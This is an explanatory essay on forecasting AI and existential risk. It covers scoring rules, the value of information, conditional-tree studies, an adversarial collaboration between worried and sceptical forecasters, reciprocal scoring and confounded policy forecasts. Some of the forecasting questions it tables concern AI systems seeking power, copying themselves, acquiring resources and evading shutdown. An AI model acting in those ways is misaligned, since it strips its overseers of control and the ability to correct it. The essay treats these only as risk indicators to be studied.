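Underestimating a catastrophe is usually a worse mistake than overestimating one, and some researchers want forecasters' scores to reflect this. Philip Tetlock tried a version of the idea in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Some experts defended a wrong forecast by saying they had made the right mistake, because an error in the other direction would have done more harm. Tetlock's "value adjustments" reduced the penalty for errors in the direction that an expert considered less harmful. Adjusting scores after the forecasts are in can't change those forecasts, but it favours people who lean in the direction with the smaller penalty. If forecasters expect the adjustment, they have a reason to lean further that way.

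Karger and colleagues discuss the dispute in their 2022 report on existential risk. Some scholars argue that underestimating a threat to humanity is much more serious than overestimating it, and that the score should reflect this. Others answer that an improper score would destroy forecasters' long-run scientific credibility. Karger and colleagues agree with the second group. They would keep values out of the score, let the tournament produce unbiased forecasts, and account for the difference between the two kinds of error only when policymakers set priorities. They say that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials instead of inflating the forecasts.

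When forecasts go to a decision maker, adjusting them for harm can distort the decision. The agency's 20% threshold already reflects that an attack costs five times as much as a filter, so if forecasters raise their probabilities because attacks are so harmful, the agency counts the harm twice. It also can't tell how much of a forecast reflects evidence and how much reflects concern, and two forecasters with the same beliefs but different values will give it different numbers.

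The case for asymmetry is stronger when officials won't work out a threshold for acting and respond only to alarming numbers. An honest forecast of 0.5% might then lead to no action on a risk that justifies substantial action. Exaggeration could help once, but officials who discovered it would have reason to discount every later forecast, including honest ones.

A proper score can punish missed disasters much more heavily than false alarms. Suppose a score counts only users who act when the forecast risk reaches 1%. The penalty is 0.99 for a missed disaster and 0.01 for a false alarm, so a miss counts 99 times as much. Yet a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% would do worse by saying 2%. Her expected penalty would be about 0.010 (0.995 × 0.01), compared with about 0.005 (0.005 × 0.99) if she answered honestly. If organisers instead multiplied the Brier score by 99 whenever a disaster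 happened, her best report would be 33%. For forecasts of quantities, *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) also offers a proper score for decision makers who consider errors in one direction worse.

Karger and colleagues, who recommend the log score, describe proper scores as treating overestimates and underestimates symmetrically. The Brier score does this for errors measured in percentage points, but the log score does not. If the true risk is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% are both wrong by 0.9 points and have the same expected Brier penalty. The log score penalises the underestimate more than five times as heavily, by 0.0141 compared with 0.0026. For errors measured as ratios, the log score penalises the overestimate more. A forecast of 10% is too high by a factor of ten and has a log penalty of 0.0713, about five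 times that of the 0.1% forecast, which is too low by the same factor.

They recommend the log score partly because it suits the kinds of mistake that matter most in this field. That is also a value judgement, so although an organiser can keep values out of the forecasts, choosing a score still involves them.

To avoid the log score's infinite penalties, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the penalty to 6.9. But this means forecasters can't enter different probabilities for a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from natural causes at 0.004%, which is too low to enter on a yes-or-no question at Metaculus.

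Karger and colleagues also predict that asymmetric scores will appeal to people who think the threats are imminent and see worries about long-run credibility as foolish. They expect the same people to overestimate the risks and insist that the overestimates are sincere. Correctly predicting who will want asymmetric scores won't show whether those people are wrong about the risks.

### Who sets the weights now

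On Metaculus, the organisers set the weights, usually to avoid double counting, and any weight other than 1 appears beside the question. A forecaster's rank depends on the weighted sum of her peer scores. Sylvain announced this system in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, along with the prizes based on the squared total. The previous system paid in proportion to the exponential of the total score, which rewarded lucky streaks more strongly.

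Metaculus also used to rank users by a points system that gave questions extra weight depending on how many people had forecast them. It dropped the system because the points were hard to understand and use. Popularity is also a poor substitute for importance, since a question about an election may attract thousands of people and one about laboratory safety only a few dozen.

ForecastBench's design gives superforecasters' answers on market questions a ninefold weight, which reflects how many questions of each kind have resolved rather than how important the questions are.

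Letting the organiser choose the weights is an old idea. *Weighted scoring rules*, a guide to the forecast-scoring software scoringrules, traces threshold weights to Matheson and Winkler, who suggested in 1976 that the experimenter might give more weight to values of particular interest. But an organiser with many users can't choose weights that suit all of them, because an agency, a rival developer and a hospital stand to lose different things. The weights have to come from each user's decision, and the next section explains how to measure what a question is worth to that decision. If an organiser publishes every forecast and outcome, each user can apply her own weights, provided she writes them down before looking at the results.

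## Which forecasting questions would change a decision about AI?

A forecasting question is worth asking before a decision if some answer to it would change what the decision maker does. Suppose a government puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5%. The disaster would cost 100, and a policy that costs 10 would prevent it. The government's threshold is therefore 10%, so for now it does without the policy and expects to lose 5. Before deciding, it could learn the answer to one of two indicator questions:

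| Indicator | Chance of Yes | Risk of disaster after Yes | Risk of disaster after No |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Y | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Both fit the government's present estimate. Weighted by their chances, the two possible risks average 5% in each row.

If the government learns the answer to X, it adopts the policy after a Yes and does without it after a No. It then expects to lose

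0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4.

That is 1 less than before, so the government should be willing to pay up to 1 for the answer. Y is worth nothing to the government, because 9% and 1% are both below the threshold and it would not adopt the policy in either case.

This saving is the value of information. For a policy that costs C and prevents a loss L, with a present risk of p and a risk of pₐ after answer a, it is

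min(C, pL) − Σ P(a) × min(C, pₐL).

The value can't be negative, because a decision maker can always ignore an answer. It also has an upper limit. If this government knew for certain whether the disaster was coming, it would pay 10 in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise, which would save it only 4.5 on average.

Y may still be the better question for someone else. Here is what each answer is worth when the policy has a different cost:

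| Cost of the policy | Threshold | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 0 |

A yes-or-no indicator is most useful to someone whose threshold for acting equals her current risk estimate. It doesn't help anyone whose threshold falls outside the range between the estimates she would hold after a yes and after a no.

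### Measuring changes in belief

Researchers who choose questions for many readers don't know each reader's threshold, so they usually measure how far an answer would move a person's estimate. Some of them call this the value of information too.

The simplest measure is the expected change in belief, Σ P(a) × |pₐ − p|, which is 4 percentage points for both X and Y. Squaring the changes instead gives the variance, which is 0.0025 for X and 0.0016 for Y. Learning the answer would improve a forecaster's expected Brier score on the disaster by the same amount. Since the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, the variance equals twice the value of information averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with losses measured in units of L. Like the Brier score, it therefore doesn't account for the government's particular threshold.

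Mutual information does the same for the log score. It starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and takes the expected fall in entropy:

Mutual information = H(p) − Σ P(a) × H(pₐ).

A person expects the answer to X to reduce her uncertainty by 0.0204 and the answer to Y to reduce it by 0.0192. Dividing by H(p), her current uncertainty, gives reductions of 10.3% for X and 9.7% for Y. By this measure the two questions are almost equally good, though one is useless to the government.

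An evidence ratio, more often called a likelihood ratio, describes a single answer instead of a whole question:

Evidence ratio = P(answer, if the disaster is coming) / P(answer, if it is not).

Multiplying the present odds of disaster by this ratio gives the new odds. A Yes on X has a ratio of 3.4. A No on Y has a ratio of 0.19, which divides the odds by more than five and is the strongest evidence either question could provide. But a No on Y wouldn't change the decision, because it lowers the odds of disaster and the government already wasn't going to adopt the policy. Moving from 5% to the 10% threshold takes a ratio of at least 2.1, and only a Yes on X reaches it. The ratio leaves out how likely the answer is, so it can't rank questions by itself, but a decision maker can use it to work out how strong the evidence would have to be.

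### Conditional trees

Forecasting researchers have spent much more effort on improving answers than on choosing questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find the questions whose answers would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the risk of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a given year, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise the estimate. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. Repeating this for two later years produced a chain of warning signs called a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions.

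The researchers turned the ideas into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick ratings, among others, to choose which questions deserved a closer look. In the main surveys, the researchers told the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. The superforecasters gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated smaller random selections.

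The table shows the average share of uncertainty about extinction that each group expected the answer to remove. The last two questions come from the forecasting sites.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling, using their money or going online | 3.55% | 1.26% |
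| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% | Not asked |
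| Before 2030, an AI passes a Turing test that two technologists have bet on | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

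The interview questions had one advantage in the comparison, because the same eight superforecasters had helped to select them, whereas the researchers chose the others mainly for their popularity. As a check, the researchers also kept two interview questions picked at random from those that did badly in the quick ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same on average as the ten popular questions. The interviews may have helped mainly by supplying many ideas, and much of the benefit may have come from selecting among them afterwards. A forecasting site could select questions this way without interviewing anyone.

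The interview questions and the questions on forecasting sites also emphasised different subjects. Harm caused by AI made up 20% of the topic labels the researchers gave to the interview questions and 7% of the labels for the sites' questions. Nearly half of the labels for the sites' questions were about AI capabilities or investment.

Some questions' average scores depend largely on one person. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems keeping many people from voting or using their money, but said that such an event would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. Learning the answer would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues kept the high rating in the average because an unusual opinion in such a small group may represent a real faction outside it. That is reasonable, but it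 means the second-best question in the table is one that most of the panel considered only slightly informative. The panel agreed most about the value of the question on pathogens, for which no individual score exceeded 5.2%.

### What would change each camp's mind?

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues searched more directly for such questions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the adversarial collaboration that failed to close the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic 80. The participants debated on a forum and in video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view before proposing questions that might settle the disagreement.

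Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and into four that they considered for about an hour. All but one resolve by 2030. For each question, participants gave the chance of a Yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was Yes. The researchers calculated what a No would imply. Every figure below is the median for its group:

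| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Uncertainty removed: concerned | Uncertainty removed: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of catastrophe has halved | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds that they can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
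| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each camp would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. Apart from that, the camps' best questions hardly overlap. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technology or an AI system actually seeking power. The sceptics' choices fit their arguments, since many of them thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The question about the self-copying test was the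 best one for bringing the camps closer to agreement, mostly because both expected a No, which would make the concerned group slightly less worried.

Most of the answers would remove almost none of the participants' uncertainty. Of the 36 questions about events by 2030, only four would remove more than 0.1% of the median sceptic's uncertainty. Six, including those on economic growth and required testing, would remove none for the median member of either camp. Each participant's own most informative question would remove more, with a median of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The group medians for each question therefore don't show a good deal of the disagreement within each camp.

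Low scores were partly inevitable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point about disagreement. If two people knew of one question that was likely to bring them together, they would already disagree less. Someone who expects to learn little may therefore still be open to persuasion, but think the event that would persuade her is unlikely to happen.

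The median forecasts also allow a rough test of whether the answers would change a decision. Suppose a government has a 1% risk threshold for acting. If it trusts the concerned group, it should act now, and none of the events would change that, because even an accepted solution to the alignment problem would leave the risk at 2%. If it trusts the sceptics, it shouldn't act, and the only event that would raise the risk above 1% is a pair of incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The sceptics gave that event a 0.25% chance. Three other events would raise the risk to exactly 1%.

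At a threshold of 0.5%, where a precaution costs 0.5 against a loss of 100, the sceptics' two best questions swap places. There is a 5% chance that superforecasters will become more worried, which would raise the estimated risk to 1%, so that answer is worth 0.05 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.025. There is a 20% chance that they will expect a technology able to cause extinction, which would raise the estimate to 0.75%, so that answer is worth 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.05. The question about technology is therefore worth twice as much, although it removes less than half as much uncertainty. The medians may come from different people, so the exact values mean little, but ranking questions by information can evidently mislead a particular user in the same way as ranking forecasters by accuracy.

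### Can people predict what would change their minds?

All these figures rest on people's predictions of how they would react to events that haven't happened. Nobody can check most of them before 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again. Some of the forecasters also struggled at first to give consistent answers. For example, someone who puts the risk of a disaster at 5% can't consistently say that an indicator is 50% likely and would raise the risk to 15%, because those two numbers imply a risk of at least 7.5%. The survey software asked people to revise such answers.

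Not everyone thinks inconsistent answers should be corrected. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post by a Metaculus employee, describes someone who starts with an estimate of 10%, considers a related event, and finds that her answers now imply 13%. The post treats this as a sign that the event is informative. Thinking about the event was useful to her, but learning whether it happens may not be. Suppose her estimate would be 13% whether or not the event happened. The post's formula compares both answers with her original 10%, which gives a 1.4% reduction in her uncertainty. That would put the question among the concerned group's best in the adversarial collaboration, although she would learn nothing from its answer.

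Another reason for caution is that people may be poor judges of which news will change their minds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the two-month collaboration, and three of them said that policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. Yet in the group's forecasts, questions about public concern and AI regulation would remove only 0.13% and 0.44% of the median member's uncertainty. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three people.

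Small changes in the procedure had large effects on the forecasts. The median concerned participant said in a ten-minute forecast that escalating AI disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. In an hour-long forecast on the same subject, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without such disasters. Both answers make sense, because a disaster would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people thought but might also frighten governments into acting. When a reader asked why experts in the conditional trees study expected a warning to raise the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that this warning, in which people lose access to voting or money, might not provoke as strong a response as deaths would.

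McCaslin and colleagues also found it hard to guess what other people would find informative. Experts had little time, so five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators stood in for them when choosing questions for the main survey. The survey also included some questions picked at random from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters had rated poorly, and one of these ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. An agency should therefore ask its critics which evidence would persuade them rather than guess.

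Forecasts of the risk "if" a policy is adopted are especially easy to misread. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a new AI law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. So a forecaster could give a higher risk if the law passes and still think the law helps. Most participants seem to have counted everything that an event would reveal about the world. That is right for an indicator, which the decision maker only observes, but to choose a policy she needs to know how the policy itself would change the risk if everything else stayed the same.

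### Answers that come too late

The most informative questions are often the last to resolve. In the conditional trees study, questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 would remove an average of 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The superforecasters' highest-rated question can resolve Yes only after AI has killed more than a million people. That answer might warn of extinction, but waiting for it would be a very bad way to decide whether to prevent smaller disasters.

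A delay reduces the value of an answer by letting some of the harm happen first. Suppose that a share s of the risk in the opening example falls before the government learns the answer to X. After a Yes, the policy still costs 10 but can prevent only what remains of the risk, so the value of the answer is

0.2 × [15(1 − s) − 10] = 1 − 3s.

If the government waits for the answer before acting, and a third of the risk comes before then, the answer is worthless. The government might instead adopt the policy now and drop it if the answer is No. A late answer would then be more useful, provided that most of the policy's cost could still be saved.

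A forecast of the answer can also be available before the decision, even if the answer won't be. If forecasters put the chance of X at r, the risk of disaster is 15r + 2.5(1 − r) per cent, which reaches 10% when r = 60%. The government should therefore adopt the policy if a forecast it trusts puts the chance of X above 60%. Organisers who know this can look for forecasters who are good at distinguishing probabilities just below 60% from those just above it.

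### Questions that work together

Scoring questions one at a time can also mislead. Y was worth nothing to the government with the 10% threshold. Suppose there is a second indicator just like it, and that the two are independent once we know whether the disaster is coming. There is a 26% chance that both will come out Yes, and the risk would then be 15.7%. The government would adopt the policy in that case, so the pair is worth

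0.258 × (15.7 − 10) = 1.5,

which is more than X. If the second indicator only repeats the first, the pair is worth nothing. Karger and colleagues accordingly recommend sets of indicators that are each closely related to the outcome but not to one another.

Few studies have measured such combinations, because the number of cases doubles with every question. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study considered all 16 combinations of four warning signs. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise almost elevenfold if all four happened and fall to about a third of that estimate if none did. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, so their results can't show how far several surprises together would move either camp.

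People may also disagree about which questions overlap. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of two questions about how well governments handle different crises. Someone who thinks a competent government will handle both well needs only one answer, while someone who sees the crises as separate problems needs both.

### From a policy choice to a set of questions

Whether the US government would require testing of AI systems was one of the questions that gave the median member of either camp no information. A government deciding whether to introduce such a rule needs other questions, and it should start from the decision it faces. Suppose it must decide by 1 July whether to require outside testing of the most capable AI models before release, in order to prevent a cyberattack that would cost 100. It estimates that the risk of the attack is 2%, that testing would prevent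 half of that risk, and that the rule would cost 0.8. The rule would prevent an expected loss of 1, so on present evidence the government should adopt it. The total expected cost, including the remaining risk, would be 1.8.

Next it needs to find out what could change that conclusion before July. The interview method from the conditional trees study would work here with a different target. Officials could ask supporters and opponents of the rule what they might learn by June that would make them switch sides. The rule stops being worthwhile if the risk is below 1.6%, or if testing prevents less than 40% of it, so events that would take either number past its limit are good candidates. Four invented questions show how the sorting works:

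| Question | Chance of Yes | After Yes | After No | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI-enabled attack shut down a hospital or power company by 1 May? | 20% | Risk is 5% | Risk is 1.25% | 0.14 |
| Will the best score on a leading test of coding pass a set level by 1 May? | 50% | Risk is 2.3% | Risk is 1.7% | 0 |
| In a trial this spring, will outside testers find most of the dangerous abilities that researchers have hidden in models? | 50% | Testing prevents 80% of the risk | Testing prevents 20% of the risk | 0.20 |
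| Will an AI-enabled attack kill more than 100 people by 2030? | – | – | – | 0, because the answer comes too late |

The best question is about the policy rather than the risk. Both studies looked for evidence about how dangerous AI is, but a policy can also be wrong because it doesn't work or costs too much, and a government can often investigate those possibilities itself. The trial is worth running if it costs less than 0.2. The government can leave out the question about coding scores, although most tournaments consist largely of such questions.

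If experts disagree about the numbers, the government can repeat the calculation with each side's figures and keep any question that would change the decision under either set. It should write down what it will do after each answer, so that nobody can explain away an inconvenient one later. A tournament organiser could then use the questions' values as importance weights, if she fixes them before forecasting begins.

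The government shouldn't discard every unlikely event because its expected value is small. McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance, which helps find questions worth forecasting but excludes rare warnings. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags". The sceptics gave only a 1% chance to a finding that AI models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, but said it would raise their estimated probability of catastrophe tenfold. If testers are going to publish their results anyway, watching for that finding takes almost no effort.

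## What can be done when the important question cannot be scored fairly or in time?

A government may identify an important question but have no fair way to score forecasts on it before it has to decide. Some outcomes won't be known until decades after the decision, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to pay the forecasters who correctly predicted it.

Other questions are about what would happen under a policy that the government may never adopt. If the government requires safety testing, nobody will see how many attacks there would have been without it.

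A warning that people heed can also prevent the event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that criminals will attack a country's hospitals, and a rival gives 5%. The government believes the first forecaster and strengthens the hospitals' defences, and the criminals give up. The first forecaster gets a worse Brier score (0.6² = 0.36) than the rival (0.05² = 0.0025), even though the hospitals would have stayed exposed if the government had believed the rival. Organisers can void the question if the government acts, but then the first forecaster gets no credit.

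### Rigour and relevance

The 2022 report on existential risk by Karger and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question is rigorous if an outcome that everyone accepts will settle it, and relevant if its answer bears on the decision. For example, it is rigorous to ask whether an AI model will pass a certain test by December, but the answer may have little relevance. The question of whether a licensing law would reduce the risk of extinction is highly relevant, but no outcome will settle it.

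Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of rigorous and relevant questions, so that the strengths of each kind make up for the weaknesses of the other. Organisers score forecasts on the rigorous questions against events. On the relevant questions, they score people on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers. Karger and colleagues call this second method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it makes forecasts less erratic or less biased, or helps to predict events that can be checked.

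A portfolio also has to balance accuracy against warning time. Forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are made, but an earlier warning leaves more time to act. Karger and colleagues rate each quality from 0 to 1 and multiply the two. Under their guesses about how fast accuracy fades, the most useful forecasts are made 5 to 10 years ahead, or 20 to 40 if accuracy fades more slowly.

They also cite simulations by Millner and Heyen, in which policymakers could rely on short-run forecasts instead of long-run ones with acceptable losses, as long as they could keep adjusting their decisions. This is encouraging for a safety rule that a government can tighten later, but it doesn't help with a decision that can't be reversed, such as letting a developer publish the files needed to run a dangerous model.

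### Clusters of early indicators

Organisers can replace one distant question with several nearer ones that bear on it. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether AI will cause major upheaval in office work by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs of this, after the researchers asked them to avoid signs that overlapped.

Overlap between signs can change the result greatly. Suppose a government puts the chance of upheaval at 10%, and each of three signs is three times as likely to appear if upheaval is coming. If the signs are otherwise independent and all three appear, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, which is a 75% chance. If all three only reflect the same event, they count as one sign, and the odds rise to 3:9, or 25%.

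Organisers can score a cluster of signs within a few years, and chance affects the cluster less than it would a single sign. But the factor of three is a judgement that nobody can check before 2040, and Karger and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to ensure that experts pick good signs. Economists face a similar problem when they estimate a policy's long-run effects from short-run measures, but they can often check the connection against past cases, which do not exist for human extinction.

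Choosing signs by their value of information, as in the previous section, makes a cluster more useful, but the scores are still not a guide to long-run judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found almost no relationship between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful answers to questions that will never resolve. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to another team's median. They can pay within days, even for a question about 2100.

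Ideally, people who expect others to aim for accuracy will do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Other answers can also be Schelling points. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable if all three give it, because nobody gains by changing their own answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the contest always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, then only 500 million is stable.

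The researchers tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 members of the public and ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil and the number of new Covid cases in India. They assigned people at random to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for predicting the outcomes, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. The third could win the same prizes only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also predicted the outcomes. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better:

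| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for predicting outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best estimates, the two kinds of accuracy prize worked about equally well (p = 0.40), and both worked better than the lottery. Participants also gave low, high and intermediate estimates for each quantity. Across the full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring improved accuracy about two-thirds as much as ordinary scoring did (p = 0.03).

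The result is promising, though the paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Matching a panel's forecasts is also more likely to be useful when the panel has a reason to be accurate. The superforecasters in this experiment were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which a panel on extinction could not do.

The paper's other study is closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with and without each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved that year correlated at 0.83. Both the ranking and the size of the effects seemed plausible. By their estimates, the best option, which combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save over 40,000 lives.

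But the forecasters underestimated how many people would die. Their median forecast for 2020 without new policies was about 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. The 2020 total was within the range they had considered possible, so that miss alone is weak evidence of poor judgement. Later research supports parts of their ranking, such as the small benefit of banning large gatherings. The support is weaker for the stay-at-home order, the single measure they ranked highest, although the order they were asked to imagine was stricter than most real ones.

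Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose each forecast is the truth plus a shared error and a personal error. When organisers subtract another team's median from a person's forecast, the shared error cancels out. If everyone has read the same flawed study and puts a 4% risk at 1%, they will all get nearly perfect scores. Larger teams average out the personal errors but don't reduce the shared error.

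The choice of panel can also decide the answer. Whatever she believes, a forecaster should put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% if she is paid to match the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and at 3% if she is paid to match its experts. If a government acts only on risks above 1%, its choice of panel would determine whether it acts.

A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't also has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 7 of 19 forecasters said the forecasts they reported had sometimes differed from what they believed, by about 15% on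 average.

Organisers can limit these dangers by also using the method on questions that will resolve soon, to check whether a panel tends to be accurate when its members agree. The 2022 report recommends pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one. It predicts that reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly as questions look further ahead, because people take more care when they expect feedback within days, but nobody had yet tested this prediction.

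### Forecasts under different policies

Organisers can score policy questions against real events by asking for two forecasts of the same outcome, one if a law passes and one if it doesn't, and scoring only the one whose condition is met. As the previous section noted, the difference between the two forecasts may not be the law's effect.

Suppose there is an even chance of a serious AI incident this year, and that the government is much more likely to pass a licensing law after one. The law would halve the risk of a major attack in either case:

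| | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an incident | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| After no incident | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct conditional forecasts | – | 9% | 5.3% |
| Effect of passing the law now | – | 5.5% | 11% |

The chance that an incident came first is 89% if the law passes and 18% if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows every number in the table will therefore get her best expected score by forecasting a 9% risk with the law and a 5.3% risk without it. An official who mistakes the difference for the law's effect will conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk, when it halves it.

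Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a common cause (here the incident) affects both the policy and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives an example in which whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of election and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. The blogger dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that markets with conditions attached give only conditional probabilities. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares the problem to research on vitamin D. People with high levels of it have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

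If organisers know the common cause, they can ask for separate forecasts with and without it. In the example, forecasters might put the risk after an incident at 10% with the law and 20% without it, and the risk after no incident at 1% with the law and 2% without it. These forecasts would show that the law halves the risk in both cases. However, people often disagree about what the common causes are.

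Karger and colleagues (2022) suggest asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. Otherwise a steep carbon tax might look useless, because forecasters expect politicians to pass it only once Florida is under water. Under the suggested wording, the correct answers about the licensing law are 5.5% with the law and 11% without it. But the law won't take effect today, so no event can settle the forecast that assumes it does, and organisers have to fall back on reciprocal scoring.

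Governments can also remove confounding by choosing at random which cases a policy applies to, as in a medical trial. An agency could require filters on a random half of a group of similar AI models. This is harder with a national law, because it usually applies to the whole country at once and leaves no comparison group.

### When the forecaster can influence the decision

Confounding can mislead an official even when forecasters are honest. Another problem arises when a forecaster can improve her score by changing what the official does.

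*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In a simplified example, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 60% prevents the outbreak and a forecast of 40% allows it, so no forecast is correct. The forecast with the best Brier score, 0.25, is exactly 50%, which leads the government to do nothing and allows the outbreak. Asking for separate forecasts with and without distancing solves this, because the forecaster can correctly report 0% with distancing and 100% without it.

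Even when correct answers exist, forecasters may score better by giving false ones. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a user wants to choose whichever of two options is likelier to succeed. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the user picks the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If she reports 20% and 25%, the user picks the second, and her expected score improves to 0.1875. She looks accurate because her false forecast of 20% is never tested, but the user's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 25%.

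The formula in the first section, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), shows why. Normally a forecaster can affect only the first term, but here she can also affect the second by steering the user towards the option whose outcome is easier to predict.

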